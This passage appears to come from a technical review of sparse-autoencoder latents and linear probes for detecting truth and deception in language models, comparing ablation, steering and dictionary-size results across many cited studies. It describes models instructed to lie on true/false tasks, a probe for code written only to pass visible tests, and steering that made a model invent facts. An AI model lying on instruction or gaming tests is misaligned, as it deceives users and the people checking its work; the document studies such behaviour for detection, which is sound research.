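If the latent's 56.1% and the model's 68.8% are both accuracies at choosing among four options, guessing would give 25%, and the latent achieves 31.1 of the model's 43.8 percentage points above chance, or about 71%. But according to the post, the researchers also made the task binary, judging each answer as correct or incorrect. Guessing would then give 50%, and calling every answer incorrect would give 75% if all four options were included. The latent's 56.1% would be much less impressive, and comparing it with the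 model's 68.8% would make little sense.

The latents were also much weaker on TruthfulQA, the benchmark about misconceptions. They may have detected something specific to MMLU or its format, or the model may have treated some of the misconceptions as true.

A search for "truth" would probably have missed this latent. The researchers noticed repeated phrases in its top passages and suggested that it might respond to repetition. The latent is useful despite this unhelpful description, but they found it through labels for sycophancy, so it isn't a success for choosing latents by description.

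### Whether the model recognises a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found latents that generalise well and affect what the model says. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Each latent's score for known entities was

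share of known entities on which it fires − share of unknown entities on which it fires,

and the score for unknown entities was the reverse. They then chose the latent whose lowest score across the four types was highest. A latent that scores 0.9 on players, cities and songs but 0.1 on films therefore ranks below one that scores 0.6 on all four. This rule helps avoid the narrow latents that transferred poorly in the previous section.

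The best latent for known entities fired on "12 Angry Men", and the best one for unknown entities fired on "20 Angry Men". Turning up the unknown-entity latent made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question in a test on unknown entities. It could also make the model refuse to say where LeBron James was born. Turning up the known-entity latent reduced refusals slightly, and in one example made the model invent a birth date for a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

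These latents track whether the model recognises a name, not whether a statement is true. Ferrando and colleagues read them at the last token of the name. "LeBron James was born in Akron" and "LeBron James was born in Paris" are identical up to that point, so each latent has the same value in both, and its AUROC for truth on such pairs is exactly 0.5.

Another of their latents is closer to what a search by description is meant to find. In an earlier model, Gemma 2B, they looked for latents whose activations differed between questions the model went on to answer correctly and questions it got wrong. The best one separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73. The passages of ordinary text that activate it most strongly concern missing information, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation.

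The same latent therefore fires on text about something unknown and, to some extent, when the model is about to answer wrongly. This is evidence that a latent for a topic can also reflect the model's own state, even though the deception latents in the game apparently didn't. Searching the latent descriptions for "unknown" or "undisclosed" could have found this latent without labels. But the researchers read it before the model answered, so it helps predict whether the model will be right but can't be used to compare one answer with another.

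### Whether the prompt asks for deception

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that change when a model is told to lie. They asked models to label statements "True" or "False" after a prompt that described the model as an honest assistant, a dishonest assistant or just an assistant. The dishonest prompt worked well on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell to 10%, from 97% under the honest prompt.

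Long and colleagues averaged each latent's value over all statements under each prompt and selected the latents whose averages differed most between the honest and dishonest prompts. One of these, at layer 16, fired almost only under the honest prompt. Another, at layer 32, fired strongly under the dishonest prompt but not the honest one. They suggest that such latents form an "honesty subspace" that could help detect deception.

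However, their selection rule can't find a latent for the truth of statements, as an example with equal numbers of true and false statements shows. Suppose each latent has value 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, and the model always follows the instruction:

| Latent fires when | Average, honest prompt | Average, dishonest prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| the statement is true | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
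| the model is about to answer "True" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| the prompt asks for deception | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first latent would be a perfect truth detector, but the rule ranks it last, tied with the second. The third ranks first, although it has the same value for every statement under a given prompt. The latents the researchers found may therefore respond to the instruction, or just to words such as "dishonest" and "deceptive", which appear in only one prompt. The study included no causal tests, so it doesn't show whether these latents affect the answers.

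### Latents that follow vocabulary

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how often latents respond to words associated with reasoning rather than to reasoning itself. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 latents that differed most between text with step-by-step reasoning and other text. Although they chose latents by this contrast rather than by description, the same problem arises because reasoning text contains many words like "wait", "but" and "let".

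They then took text without reasoning and inserted a few of the tokens on which a latent fired most strongly. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the latents fired in response. For each remaining latent, a language model wrote new texts that contained no reasoning but still triggered it, and reworded reasoning texts so that they kept their meaning but no longer triggered it. No latent passed all the tests.

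The penalty on active latents may help explain this. As described in an earlier section, the L1 penalty reduces each component by λ/2 and sets any smaller than that to zero. Suppose a reasoning text's activation has a component of size 3 for the word "wait". The rest of the reasoning signal also has length 3, but it is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, so each component has size 0.3. With λ = 1, the latent for "wait" keeps a value of 2.5 and the other 100 drop to zero. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simplified model in which the dictionary already contains the right directions.

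The tests are demanding because the researchers classified each latent by the strongest effect among several ways of inserting tokens, and the language model searched specifically for counterexamples. A probe trained on labels might also fail them, so the study doesn't show that probes do better. Similar tests would still be useful for latents described as "deception". For example, a researcher could insert words such as "betrayed" into an honest speech, and reword a lie to remove any reference to secrecy.

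### Whether a description predicts an effect

A description that correctly identifies the text on which a latent fires may still poorly predict the effect of changing the latent's value. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined this by adding different multiples of a latent's decoder direction to a model's activations. They also compared changing one latent with changing several at once.

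One latent in Qwen3-1.7B had the description "AI self-disclaimer" because its top passages included statements like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the description also named the latent's effect, adding the direction should produce more disclaimers and subtracting it should produce fewer. The researchers asked the model questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient:

| Multiple of the direction | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
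|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Disclaimers became less common in both directions. At +500, the model often wrote about being deep in contemplation instead. But much of this text was repetitive, and only 12 of 96 answers met the researchers' standard for intact text, compared with 89 of 96 without any change. Some of the drop in disclaimers may therefore reflect damage to the output.

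A similar latent in Gemma-2-2B gave a clearer result. Subtracting 200 times its direction left 89% of the answers intact. The share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, as the latent's description would suggest, but the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%, which the description gave no reason to expect.

Changing several latents together could also have effects that their descriptions don't suggest. In Qwen, the researchers suppressed three latents described as being about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Some answers about making tomato soup or changing a tyre then contained meaningless codes in place of ingredients or instructions. Across all six test prompts, these codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers used random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount.

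These cases don't show how often descriptions fail. A latent described as "humans creating art" changed the use of philosophical words fairly steadily, and a search through the top 50 latents in Qwen found no other clear example of a switch between two styles. The descriptions also came from the researchers' samples of model output, so a larger and more varied collection of text might have produced better descriptions.

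According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, Huang and colleagues also found that even high-confidence descriptions of individual neurons had little causal support. Arad and colleagues found that latents that scored high for matching the input rarely scored high for affecting the output. A latent that detects lies well may therefore be a poor choice for preventing them.

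## Whether the features or the direction drive the model's answers

A probe that separates true statements from false ones shows that the activations contain information about truth, but the model may not use that information when it answers. To test this, researchers change the activations and check whether the answer changes. Changing them along an accurate probe's direction often has little effect on the output, and the effect of changing sparse-autoencoder latents depends heavily on how researchers choose the latents.

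### Removing and adding

Suppose an activation has two entries, both +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A probe that reads only the first entry classifies every statement correctly, even if the model's later layers don't use that entry.

Researchers can test this by removing a component, which means setting it to zero or to its average. They can also add one, which means pushing the activation along a chosen direction. The table shows the results for two rules that the later layers might follow:

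| The model answers "True" if | Set first entry to 0 | Set second entry to 0 | Add 3 to the first entry of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| the second entry is positive | no change | every answer becomes "False" | no change |
| the sum of both is positive | no change | no change | "False" becomes "True" |

Under the first rule, the probe is perfect, but the model doesn't use the entry the probe reads to produce its answer. Under the second, the model uses both entries, but removing either one doesn't change the answer because the other still has the right sign. So if removing an entry has no effect, the model may have a second copy of the information.

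If a component were zero on all ordinary text, adding to it might still change the model's answer, even though it had never influenced one before. A changed answer after an addition therefore shows only that the model responds to the component. If removing the component changes the answer, that is better evidence that the model was using it. Both tests need a comparison with random components, because any large enough change can disrupt the output.

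*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the information a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance fell. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not reliably indicate how much the model's performance depended on it.

### A truth probe split into latents

Tiwari and colleagues applied the removal test to truth. They had Gemma-2-9B-Instruct label factual statements "True" or "False" and told it to answer incorrectly. The statements came from Bürger and colleagues' six topics, in affirmative and negated versions. They used the general truth direction t_G as the probe, which still had an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 20 under this instruction.

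They decided against logistic regression because the latents with the largest weights depended on the strength of regularisation. With strong regularisation, only about 4 of the top 30 latents were also in the top 30 without it.

The SAE had 16,384 latents, which they ranked in two ways:

1. by alignment with the probe, |w · dᵢ|, where w is the probe's direction and dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction;
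2. by the answer's sensitivity to the latent, meaning how much a tiny change in its value would alter the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False".

The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents, compared with about 0.6 expected by chance. The overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 latents.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed latents by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation, where fᵢ is the latent's value. Removing 16 latents that were high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing latents that were high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random latents changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals had not broken its output.

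The gap is smaller in the robustness checks. Over five samples, removing 23 shared latents changed 10.5% of the answers, while removing 23 probe-only latents changed 5.9%. When the researchers ranked latents on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%. Removing shared latents changed more answers each time, but the comparison of 27% with 6% overstates the usual difference.

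The effect also depended on the topic and on whether the statement was affirmative or negated. Removing 16 shared latents changed 24% of the answers for affirmative statements about Spanish words. Among statements about classes of animals, it changed none of the answers for affirmative ones and 14% for negated ones. Removing more latents did not always change more answers. The share of changed answers peaked at 31% with 96 latents and fell to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked latents pushed the answer the other way.

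### More "False", not more correct

On 800 statements, removing 16 shared latents changed 86 of the model's 710 "True" answers to "False" (12%) and 4 of its "False" answers to "True" (4%). The removal therefore favoured "False", but part of the gap between 86 and 4 arises because the model had given many more "True" answers to begin with.

Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, which means about 74 of the 90 changes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The model had been told to lie, so the removal made it follow that instruction more often.

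Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared latents carry the truth signal, and removing them takes away evidence for "True". The first rule in the table above behaves this way. But latents that merely promote the word "True" would produce the same pattern, and the sensitivity ranking favours such latents. The activations also came from the last token before the answer, where the model is choosing that word. Asking "Is this statement false?" could separate the two explanations, because a true statement would then call for the opposite answer.

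### The direction matters more than the ranking suggests

The title *Decodability is Not Causality* might suggest that the truth probe reads something the model doesn't use. The other results point the other way. These are averages over five samples, with 16 latents removed in each row except the first:

| Removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% | – |
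| Latents that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Latents high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Latents most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Latents to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random latents | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the probe's whole direction changed the most answers, so the model was using at least some of the information the probe detects. Choosing latents by alignment alone is the weak step because it ignores how strongly they activate. A latent with an alignment of 0.1 and an activation of 20 contributes 2 to the probe's score, but it ranks below a latent with an alignment of 0.5 and an activation of 1, which contributes only 0.5.

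The second row corrects for this. Tiwari and colleagues trained a weight between 0 and 1 for each latent to reproduce the probe's score with as few latents as possible. Only 3 of the resulting top 16 were also among the 16 most aligned latents, yet they changed nearly three times as many answers. The size of the change to the activation doesn't explain why the most aligned latents did so poorly, since removing them took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared latents.

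About 82% of answers stayed the same even with the whole direction removed. The model may have had other copies of the information, or it may have answered "True" for reasons unrelated to the statement. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It is reported in a preprint and covers one model, one layer, one SAE and one task, in which the model was told to lie.

A second test shows why one should first check how much of a probe's signal the SAE keeps. The probe, on Qwen3-8B, detects code written only to pass the visible tests. The SAE's reconstruction kept 26% of the probe's margin (the gap between its scores for such code and for other code), and the other 74% was in the reconstruction error. Removing aligned latents changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction and almost none on the original activation.

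Tiwari and colleagues report that reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the activations for the truth probe on Gemma. Like explained variance, this average could stay high even if the SAE lost a small truth component.

### A task with known variables

Nobody knows in advance which variables a model uses to judge truth, so it is hard to say what a perfect set of latents would achieve. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, chose a task where earlier research had identified the variables. GPT-2 Small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". The variables are the name that should come next, the repeated name and the order in which the two names first appear.

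With these variables as labels, they built a dictionary of supervised features. The feature for "the next name is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where this holds, minus the average over all prompts. This is close to a difference of means, with one vector for each possible value. They then ran three tests on the supervised features and on SAEs:

- **Sufficiency:** replace the activations with their reconstructions and check whether the model can still do the task.
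- **Necessity:** replace the activations with their average plus the reconstruction error, and check whether the model fails.
- **Control:** change one variable, such as the next name, and check whether the model gives the same output as it would if the prompt itself had changed.

The necessity test is useful because a reconstruction can be good enough for the task even when the reconstruction error contains a second copy of the information. Basic SAEs with an L1 penalty did well on the first two tests when trained on prompts for this task, but not when trained on ordinary web text.

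In the control test, each SAE edit could remove and add two latents in total. The researchers also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because an edit that overwrote all of it would succeed without separating the variables. The basic SAEs did much worse than the supervised features, but two newer types, gated SAEs and TopK SAEs, came close, especially when the researchers could pick the latents that worked best for each edit. SAEs with random decoder directions did far worse, so training had produced something useful.

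In *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, Makelov (2024) had already followed up an earlier version of this comparison and found that, with a simple rule for choosing good SAEs, TopK SAEs almost matched the supervised features.

So supervised directions don't always control a model better than SAE latents. However, the conditions favoured the SAEs. The successful ones had been trained on prompts for this one task, and in the most flexible test the researchers picked latents by comparing the activation with that of the target prompt. The equivalent for truth would be to train an SAE on true and false statements and choose latents by comparing each statement with its opposite, which is much closer to a labelled method than picking a latent from a general-purpose SAE.

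### AxBench

Steering means adding a direction to the model's activations so that a concept appears in its output. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods for detecting concepts and steering, using two sizes of Gemma 2. They took 500 descriptions of SAE latents as concepts for each of four model layers and had a language model write 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

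Another language model rated each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. The overall score is 0 if any rating is 0, as when a fluent answer ignores the concept.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
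| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe and the difference of means are equally good at detection, but the probe is much worse at steering. Marks and Tegmark had found a similar pattern for truth in their interventions. The direction that steered best was one Wu and colleagues had trained partly to make the model write about the concept.

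Labels greatly improved the SAE's detection of concepts but did not improve its steering, so the latent that fires most reliably on a concept may not be one that makes the model produce that concept. High detection scores are also weak evidence about the model here, because a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

Wu and colleagues attribute the poor scores partly to the latents' descriptions, which often concern particular words instead of broader ideas. A latent with a poor score may therefore be useful but wrongly described.

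### Two replies, with different supervision

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that the problem is how researchers choose latents. Some latents respond to words in the input, while others raise the probability of words in the output. One latent in Gemma fired on the word "primary". When the researchers turned it up, the model eventually repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". Turning up another latent, associated with "hair", led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

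They measure this with an output score, which needs no examples of the concept. For each latent, they find the 20 words that its decoder direction promotes most. They then turn the latent up after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check how likely the highest-ranked of these words becomes.

Arad and colleagues report that discarding latents with low output scores makes SAE steering two to three times as good. Two steps contribute to this:

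| Gemma-2-9B | Wu and colleagues' result | Arad and colleagues' rerun, no filter | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| Layer 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

At layer 31, most of the improvement came from rerunning the benchmark, before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that different test instructions or an inconsistent judge could explain this. The filter contributed more at layer 20.

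AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so when the filter drops a latent, it also drops that concept from the average. The scores for other methods still cover every concept. A fair comparison would require rescoring the difference of means on only the remaining concepts.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the descriptions with labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users add tags such as "baseball", and measured how well each latent's firing predicted each tag. They discarded rare tags and latents with low output scores, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. These latents steered less well than prompting, but on several forums they roughly matched Wu and colleagues' result for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights.

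Most of the improvement seems to come from the labels, because leaving out the output score made steering only modestly worse. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on the AxBench concepts, so some of the improvement probably came from easier concepts. Easier concepts don't explain all of it, since the gap between SAEs and prompting in how well the output included the concept also mostly closed.

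| Study | How the researchers chose latents | Concept labels | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | written descriptions | no | worse than difference of means |
| Wu and colleagues | best detector on labelled examples | yes | no improvement |
| Arad and colleagues | description, then measured effect on output | no | close to or above the best trained direction |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | best match with user tags, then effect on output | yes | close to LoRA, below prompting |

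Choosing latents with labels helped Jørgensen and Hansen but not Wu and colleagues. These results are compatible because Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for every concept on their list, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts that matched a latent well. Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE has a good latent for a concept chosen in advance, such as truth.

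Neither reply tested truth, and the output score might not suit it. To score well, a truth latent would presumably need to promote words such as "true" or "correct". Turning up such a latent could then make the model say "True" more often without making its answers more accurate, much as removing latents from Gemma made it say "False" more often.

### Latents that point the right way but never fire

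A latent's decoder direction determines how well it aligns with a probe, but its encoder determines whether it fires. Because latent values can't be negative, a latent that fires on true statements, for example, stays at zero on false ones, even if its decoder lies exactly along the truth direction. Removing the latent therefore doesn't change a false statement's activation, but subtracting its decoder direction from a true statement's activation would push that activation towards falsehood.

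*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a July 2026 audit by one independent researcher, measured how often a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent matches a feature's direction but doesn't fire when the feature is present. It used a toy network with 22 known features, matched each feature to the latent with the closest decoder direction, and then gave the SAE inputs containing only that feature. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents never fired, although their decoder directions had cosine similarities above 0.999 with the features.

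In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents (77%) never fired. Most of the 22 matches had failed a standard test of recovery, a cosine of at least 0.90, although the abstract describes these features as having passed it. In a rerun with fixed random settings, 18 matches passed, and 3 of those 18 latents (17%) never fired. The rate for the well-trained SAE was still 2 of 22.

These silent latents could still be used for steering. Forcing one on, with the sign reversed, raised the missing feature in the output about 310 times as much as it moved the average other feature. A latent can therefore work well for changing a property even if it is useless for monitoring it.

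*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents similar to a probe's direction tend to steer about as well as those chosen by standard statistical scores. Tiwari and colleagues, however, found that the latents most aligned with their probe had little effect on the answer. The results may differ partly because the first comes from adding latents, which works whether or not they fire, while the second comes from removing them, which works only if they fire. This can only be part of the explanation, because Tiwari and colleagues' aligned latents did fire and the tasks also differ.

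The audit included a small check on a real model, testing 83 concepts on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. It used a difference of means as the target direction for each concept and lowered the cosine threshold for a match to 0.5. Seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those seven latents never fired on its concept. Without the threshold, the same latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

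## What a comparison can show about how a concept is represented

Suppose a probe trained on labels separates true from false statements well, but no single latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does. At least four accounts of the model predict this gap, so the gap alone does not show that the SAE has failed or that the model has no feature for truth.

### Four explanations for one gap

1. Missed variable: the model stores truth along one direction, and the SAE leaves it out.
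2. Divided variable: the model stores truth along one direction, and the SAE rebuilds it from several latents.
3. Several truths: the model has separate variables for truth in different domains.
4. Correlates only: the model has no truth variable. It represents other properties that tend to go with truth, and the probe adds them up.

More than one of these can be true at once. Ying and colleagues, for example, found both general and domain-specific truth directions in the same model. *SynthSAEBench* showed with synthetic activations that SAEs can miss features that exist.

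The "correlates only" account is easy to confuse with one in which the SAE divides a single truth variable among several latents, because in both cases a probe can be more accurate than any single latent. Suppose a model represents five properties, such as whether people often repeat a claim, and each agrees with truth on 80% of statements, with independent errors. A probe that takes the majority of the five is right on 94% of statements, and with nine such properties it is right on 98%. A latent for any one property is right on at most 80%.

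If the model has a truth variable, later layers can respond to the combined score, but if it has only the correlates of truth, nothing except the probe combines them. A classifier trained at one layer can't distinguish these two accounts, however accurate it is.

| Account | Best single latent | Many latents, combined with labels | Transfer of a probe on raw activations | Changing the activations |
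|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed variable | near chance | near chance | good | the probe's direction affects answers, the latents don't |
| Divided variable | partial | close to the raw activation | good | the latents affect answers when changed together |
| Several truths | good in one domain, weak in others | close to the raw activation in domains used for training | poor, unless training covers many domains | each direction mainly affects its own domain |
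| Correlates only | as good as the best correlate | close to the raw activation | fails where the correlates stop matching truth | little effect, or only the effect of a correlate |
| Results that can't tell them apart | a weak score on mixed statements fits all four | a strong score rules out only a missed variable | failure can fit all four | no effect may mean that the model has a second copy |

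A strong score from many latents is fairly easy to interpret. On physical common sense, Kantamneni and colleagues' best probe on 128 latents did almost as well as a probe on the raw activation, so the SAE can't have lost everything the probe uses on that dataset. The other three accounts remain possible.

When a probe trained on one domain fails on another, the result is harder to interpret. The model may represent truth differently in each domain, or the probe may have learned something that only correlates with truth. But the model may also have a single truth variable that the probe didn't pick up. Successful transfer is better evidence for a general truth variable, though a probe that learned a correlate can also transfer if both datasets share that correlate.

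Changing a model's answers by intervening on a direction also doesn't show whether that direction represents truth or something correlated with it. Tiwari and colleagues changed some of Gemma's answers by removing the truth direction, but directions for correlates can affect answers too, as Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text did.

The most useful test statements are therefore those on which the correlates are misleading. In the five-property example, a researcher could collect statements on which at least three properties disagree with truth. The majority probe gets all of them wrong, but a probe that reads a real truth variable should still get most of them right. Marks and Tegmark did something like this for one correlate, text likelihood, by using negated statements, where likely text is often false, but doing it for every correlate would require a list of them.

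### What a low cosine can show

Researchers often look for a truth latent by computing the cosine between the probe's direction and each latent's decoder direction. If the highest cosine is low, the dictionary may have no single latent for truth, but it could still represent truth.

Suppose the truth direction w is made of m latents with equal weights, and their decoder directions d₁ to dₘ are at right angles to one another:

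w = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / √m.

The cosine between w and any one of these m latents is then 1/√m. It is 0.25 for 16 latents and 0.1 for 100, even though the latents together reconstruct w exactly.

As a baseline, the cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in size, which is 0.017 for Gemma-2-9B's 3,584-dimensional activations. When a truth direction is compared with 16,384 random directions, the largest cosine is about 0.07, ignoring sign. A truth direction divided equally among 200 latents also has a best cosine of 0.07. A low best cosine therefore can't show whether a concept is spread over many latents or missing from the dictionary.

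Adding latents together helps to distinguish a concept that is spread across many latents from chance alignment. If truth consists of 200 perpendicular latents, their sum has a cosine of 1 with the truth direction. If the dictionary consists of random directions, choosing the 200 best-aligned ones and adding them with the right signs gives a cosine of only about 0.56. The number of latents has to be limited because the full set of 16,384 random directions spans the whole space, so some weighted sum of them matches any direction exactly, including one for a meaningless property.

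The baseline of 0.07 may also be too low for real models. Ying and colleagues found that most of the variation in activations with 8,192 entries lay along fewer than 100 directions. If the probe and the decoder directions both lay in a space of 100 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.40 with the probe, nearly the same as the 0.41 for a truth direction divided among six latents. Probes trained on the same activations with shuffled labels would give a better baseline, since their directions reflect where the activations vary.

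### How many latents a concept needs

The number m in this calculation depends on the dictionary as well as the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so that a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE might learn nine latents, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

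Changing the dictionary has a large effect on a search for "blue". In the small SAE, one latent fires on everything blue, with an AUROC of 1. In the larger SAE, the "blue square" latent fires on a third of the blue inputs and on nothing else, so its AUROC is only 0.67.

Suppose a network represents blue and square with perpendicular directions of equal length. If a latent for blue splits by shape, the decoder of the new latent for blue squares may be the sum of the two directions. Its cosine with blue is then 0.71 instead of 1, even though the network hasn't changed. A truth latent could split by topic in the same way.

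Leask and colleagues found two kinds of evidence that real dictionaries vary like this. They first moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, using eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma 2 2B. Some latents improved the reconstruction, which meant they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in a dictionary half that size had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. Other latents made the reconstruction worse because the combined dictionary was representing the same information twice.

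They then trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It broke each latent into about four more basic ones on average. For example, the parts of a latent for Albert Einstein included scientists, famous people and Germany. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so these breakdowns were far from complete. Still, when GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

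Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features. If they are right, a finding that an SAE needs 16 latents for truth applies only to that SAE. A researcher who finds no truth latent in a dictionary should try larger and smaller ones before drawing conclusions about the model.

The right dictionary size is unclear. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that if a dictionary has fewer latents than there are concepts, some concepts go missing or share a latent. If it has more, some latents stay inactive or duplicate others. Applying this to truth requires deciding whether truth counts as one concept or several, which the comparison is partly meant to find out.

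A model may also represent a concept as a curve rather than a single direction. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* found that, in real models, SAE latents each covered part of a curved shape in activation space and overlapped with others. For temperature, one latent responded to cold weather at one end of the curve and another to extreme heat at the other. If a model represented degrees of certainty along a curve, one latent might respond to established facts and another to disputed claims, and each would be a weak truth detector by itself. A linear probe trained on labels would find only the best straight line through the curve, so its direction wouldn't match the model's representation either. Goodfire groups latents by how their firing patterns depend on one another, which needs no labels, but doesn't report a shape for truth.

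### Different latents from the same data

Dictionaries can differ even when they have the same size and training data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

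For Pythia-160M, a small model, 42% of about 33,000 latents were shared between SAEs. For Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 latents were shared. Even across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents appeared in only one. Many of these had clear meanings, so a single training run probably misses some interpretable features.

ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs did. Longer training increased agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Latents found in every run tended to fire often. A truth latent that fired rarely could therefore appear in one run and not in the next, so failing to find one in a single SAE is weak evidence even about SAEs of that type.

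In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) interpret the instability differently. Their theory assumes that the model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features. An SAE with too few latents for all of them should learn the most common ones, and larger SAEs should add rarer ones while still learning the common ones. The theory also predicts that a broad feature that disappears when it splits into narrower ones will return in a large enough SAE.

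They tested these predictions on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with about 4,000 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. In some hierarchies, such as geographical places, recovery of the broad features fell and then rose. These results are evidence against the view that latents simply become narrower as dictionaries grow.

Under the theory, if truth is one of the basic features and common enough in the training text, the same truth latent should appear in all sufficiently large SAE dictionaries with a suitable number of active latents. If it never appears, the model may lack such a feature, or the feature may be so rare that finding it would require a larger dictionary than any tested. It is also uncertain whether the results apply to truth, because the experiments used embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text, whereas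 most truth experiments use the activation of a single token.

### Whether unstable latents matter

Two SAEs can have different latents but contain the same information. Suppose truth and two unrelated properties have the perpendicular directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). One SAE has a latent for each direction. Another has latents with the directions (1/3, −2/3, −2/3), (−2/3, 1/3, −2/3) and (−2/3, −2/3, 1/3), which are also perpendicular. No latent in one SAE has an absolute cosine above 0.67 with any latent in the other, so none would count as shared. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, and a weighted sum of the second set gives the truth direction exactly.

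*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that latents that vary between runs carry little predictive information and lie in small subspaces that do recur. Researchers who compare only individual latents may therefore miss a stable group of them.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested how much training data SAEs need to learn the same latents, by comparing SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a close match in the reference rose from 2% to 29% with more training data. But even with 5 million activations, the best single latent detected concepts chosen in advance about as well as the best latent in the reference. So an SAE can have a useful detector for a concept even if few of its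 latents match those in another SAE.

This result weakens the argument that latents are useless because they are unstable, but it also makes a latent's success as a detector weaker evidence of how the model represents the concept. If several quite different latents detect a concept equally well, they cannot all match the model's own feature.

Even whether two latents match depends on the measure. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three:

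- decoder similarity, which compares the latents' directions;
- activation similarity, which compares the inputs on which they fire and how strongly;
- causal similarity, which compares how removing each latent changes the model's output.

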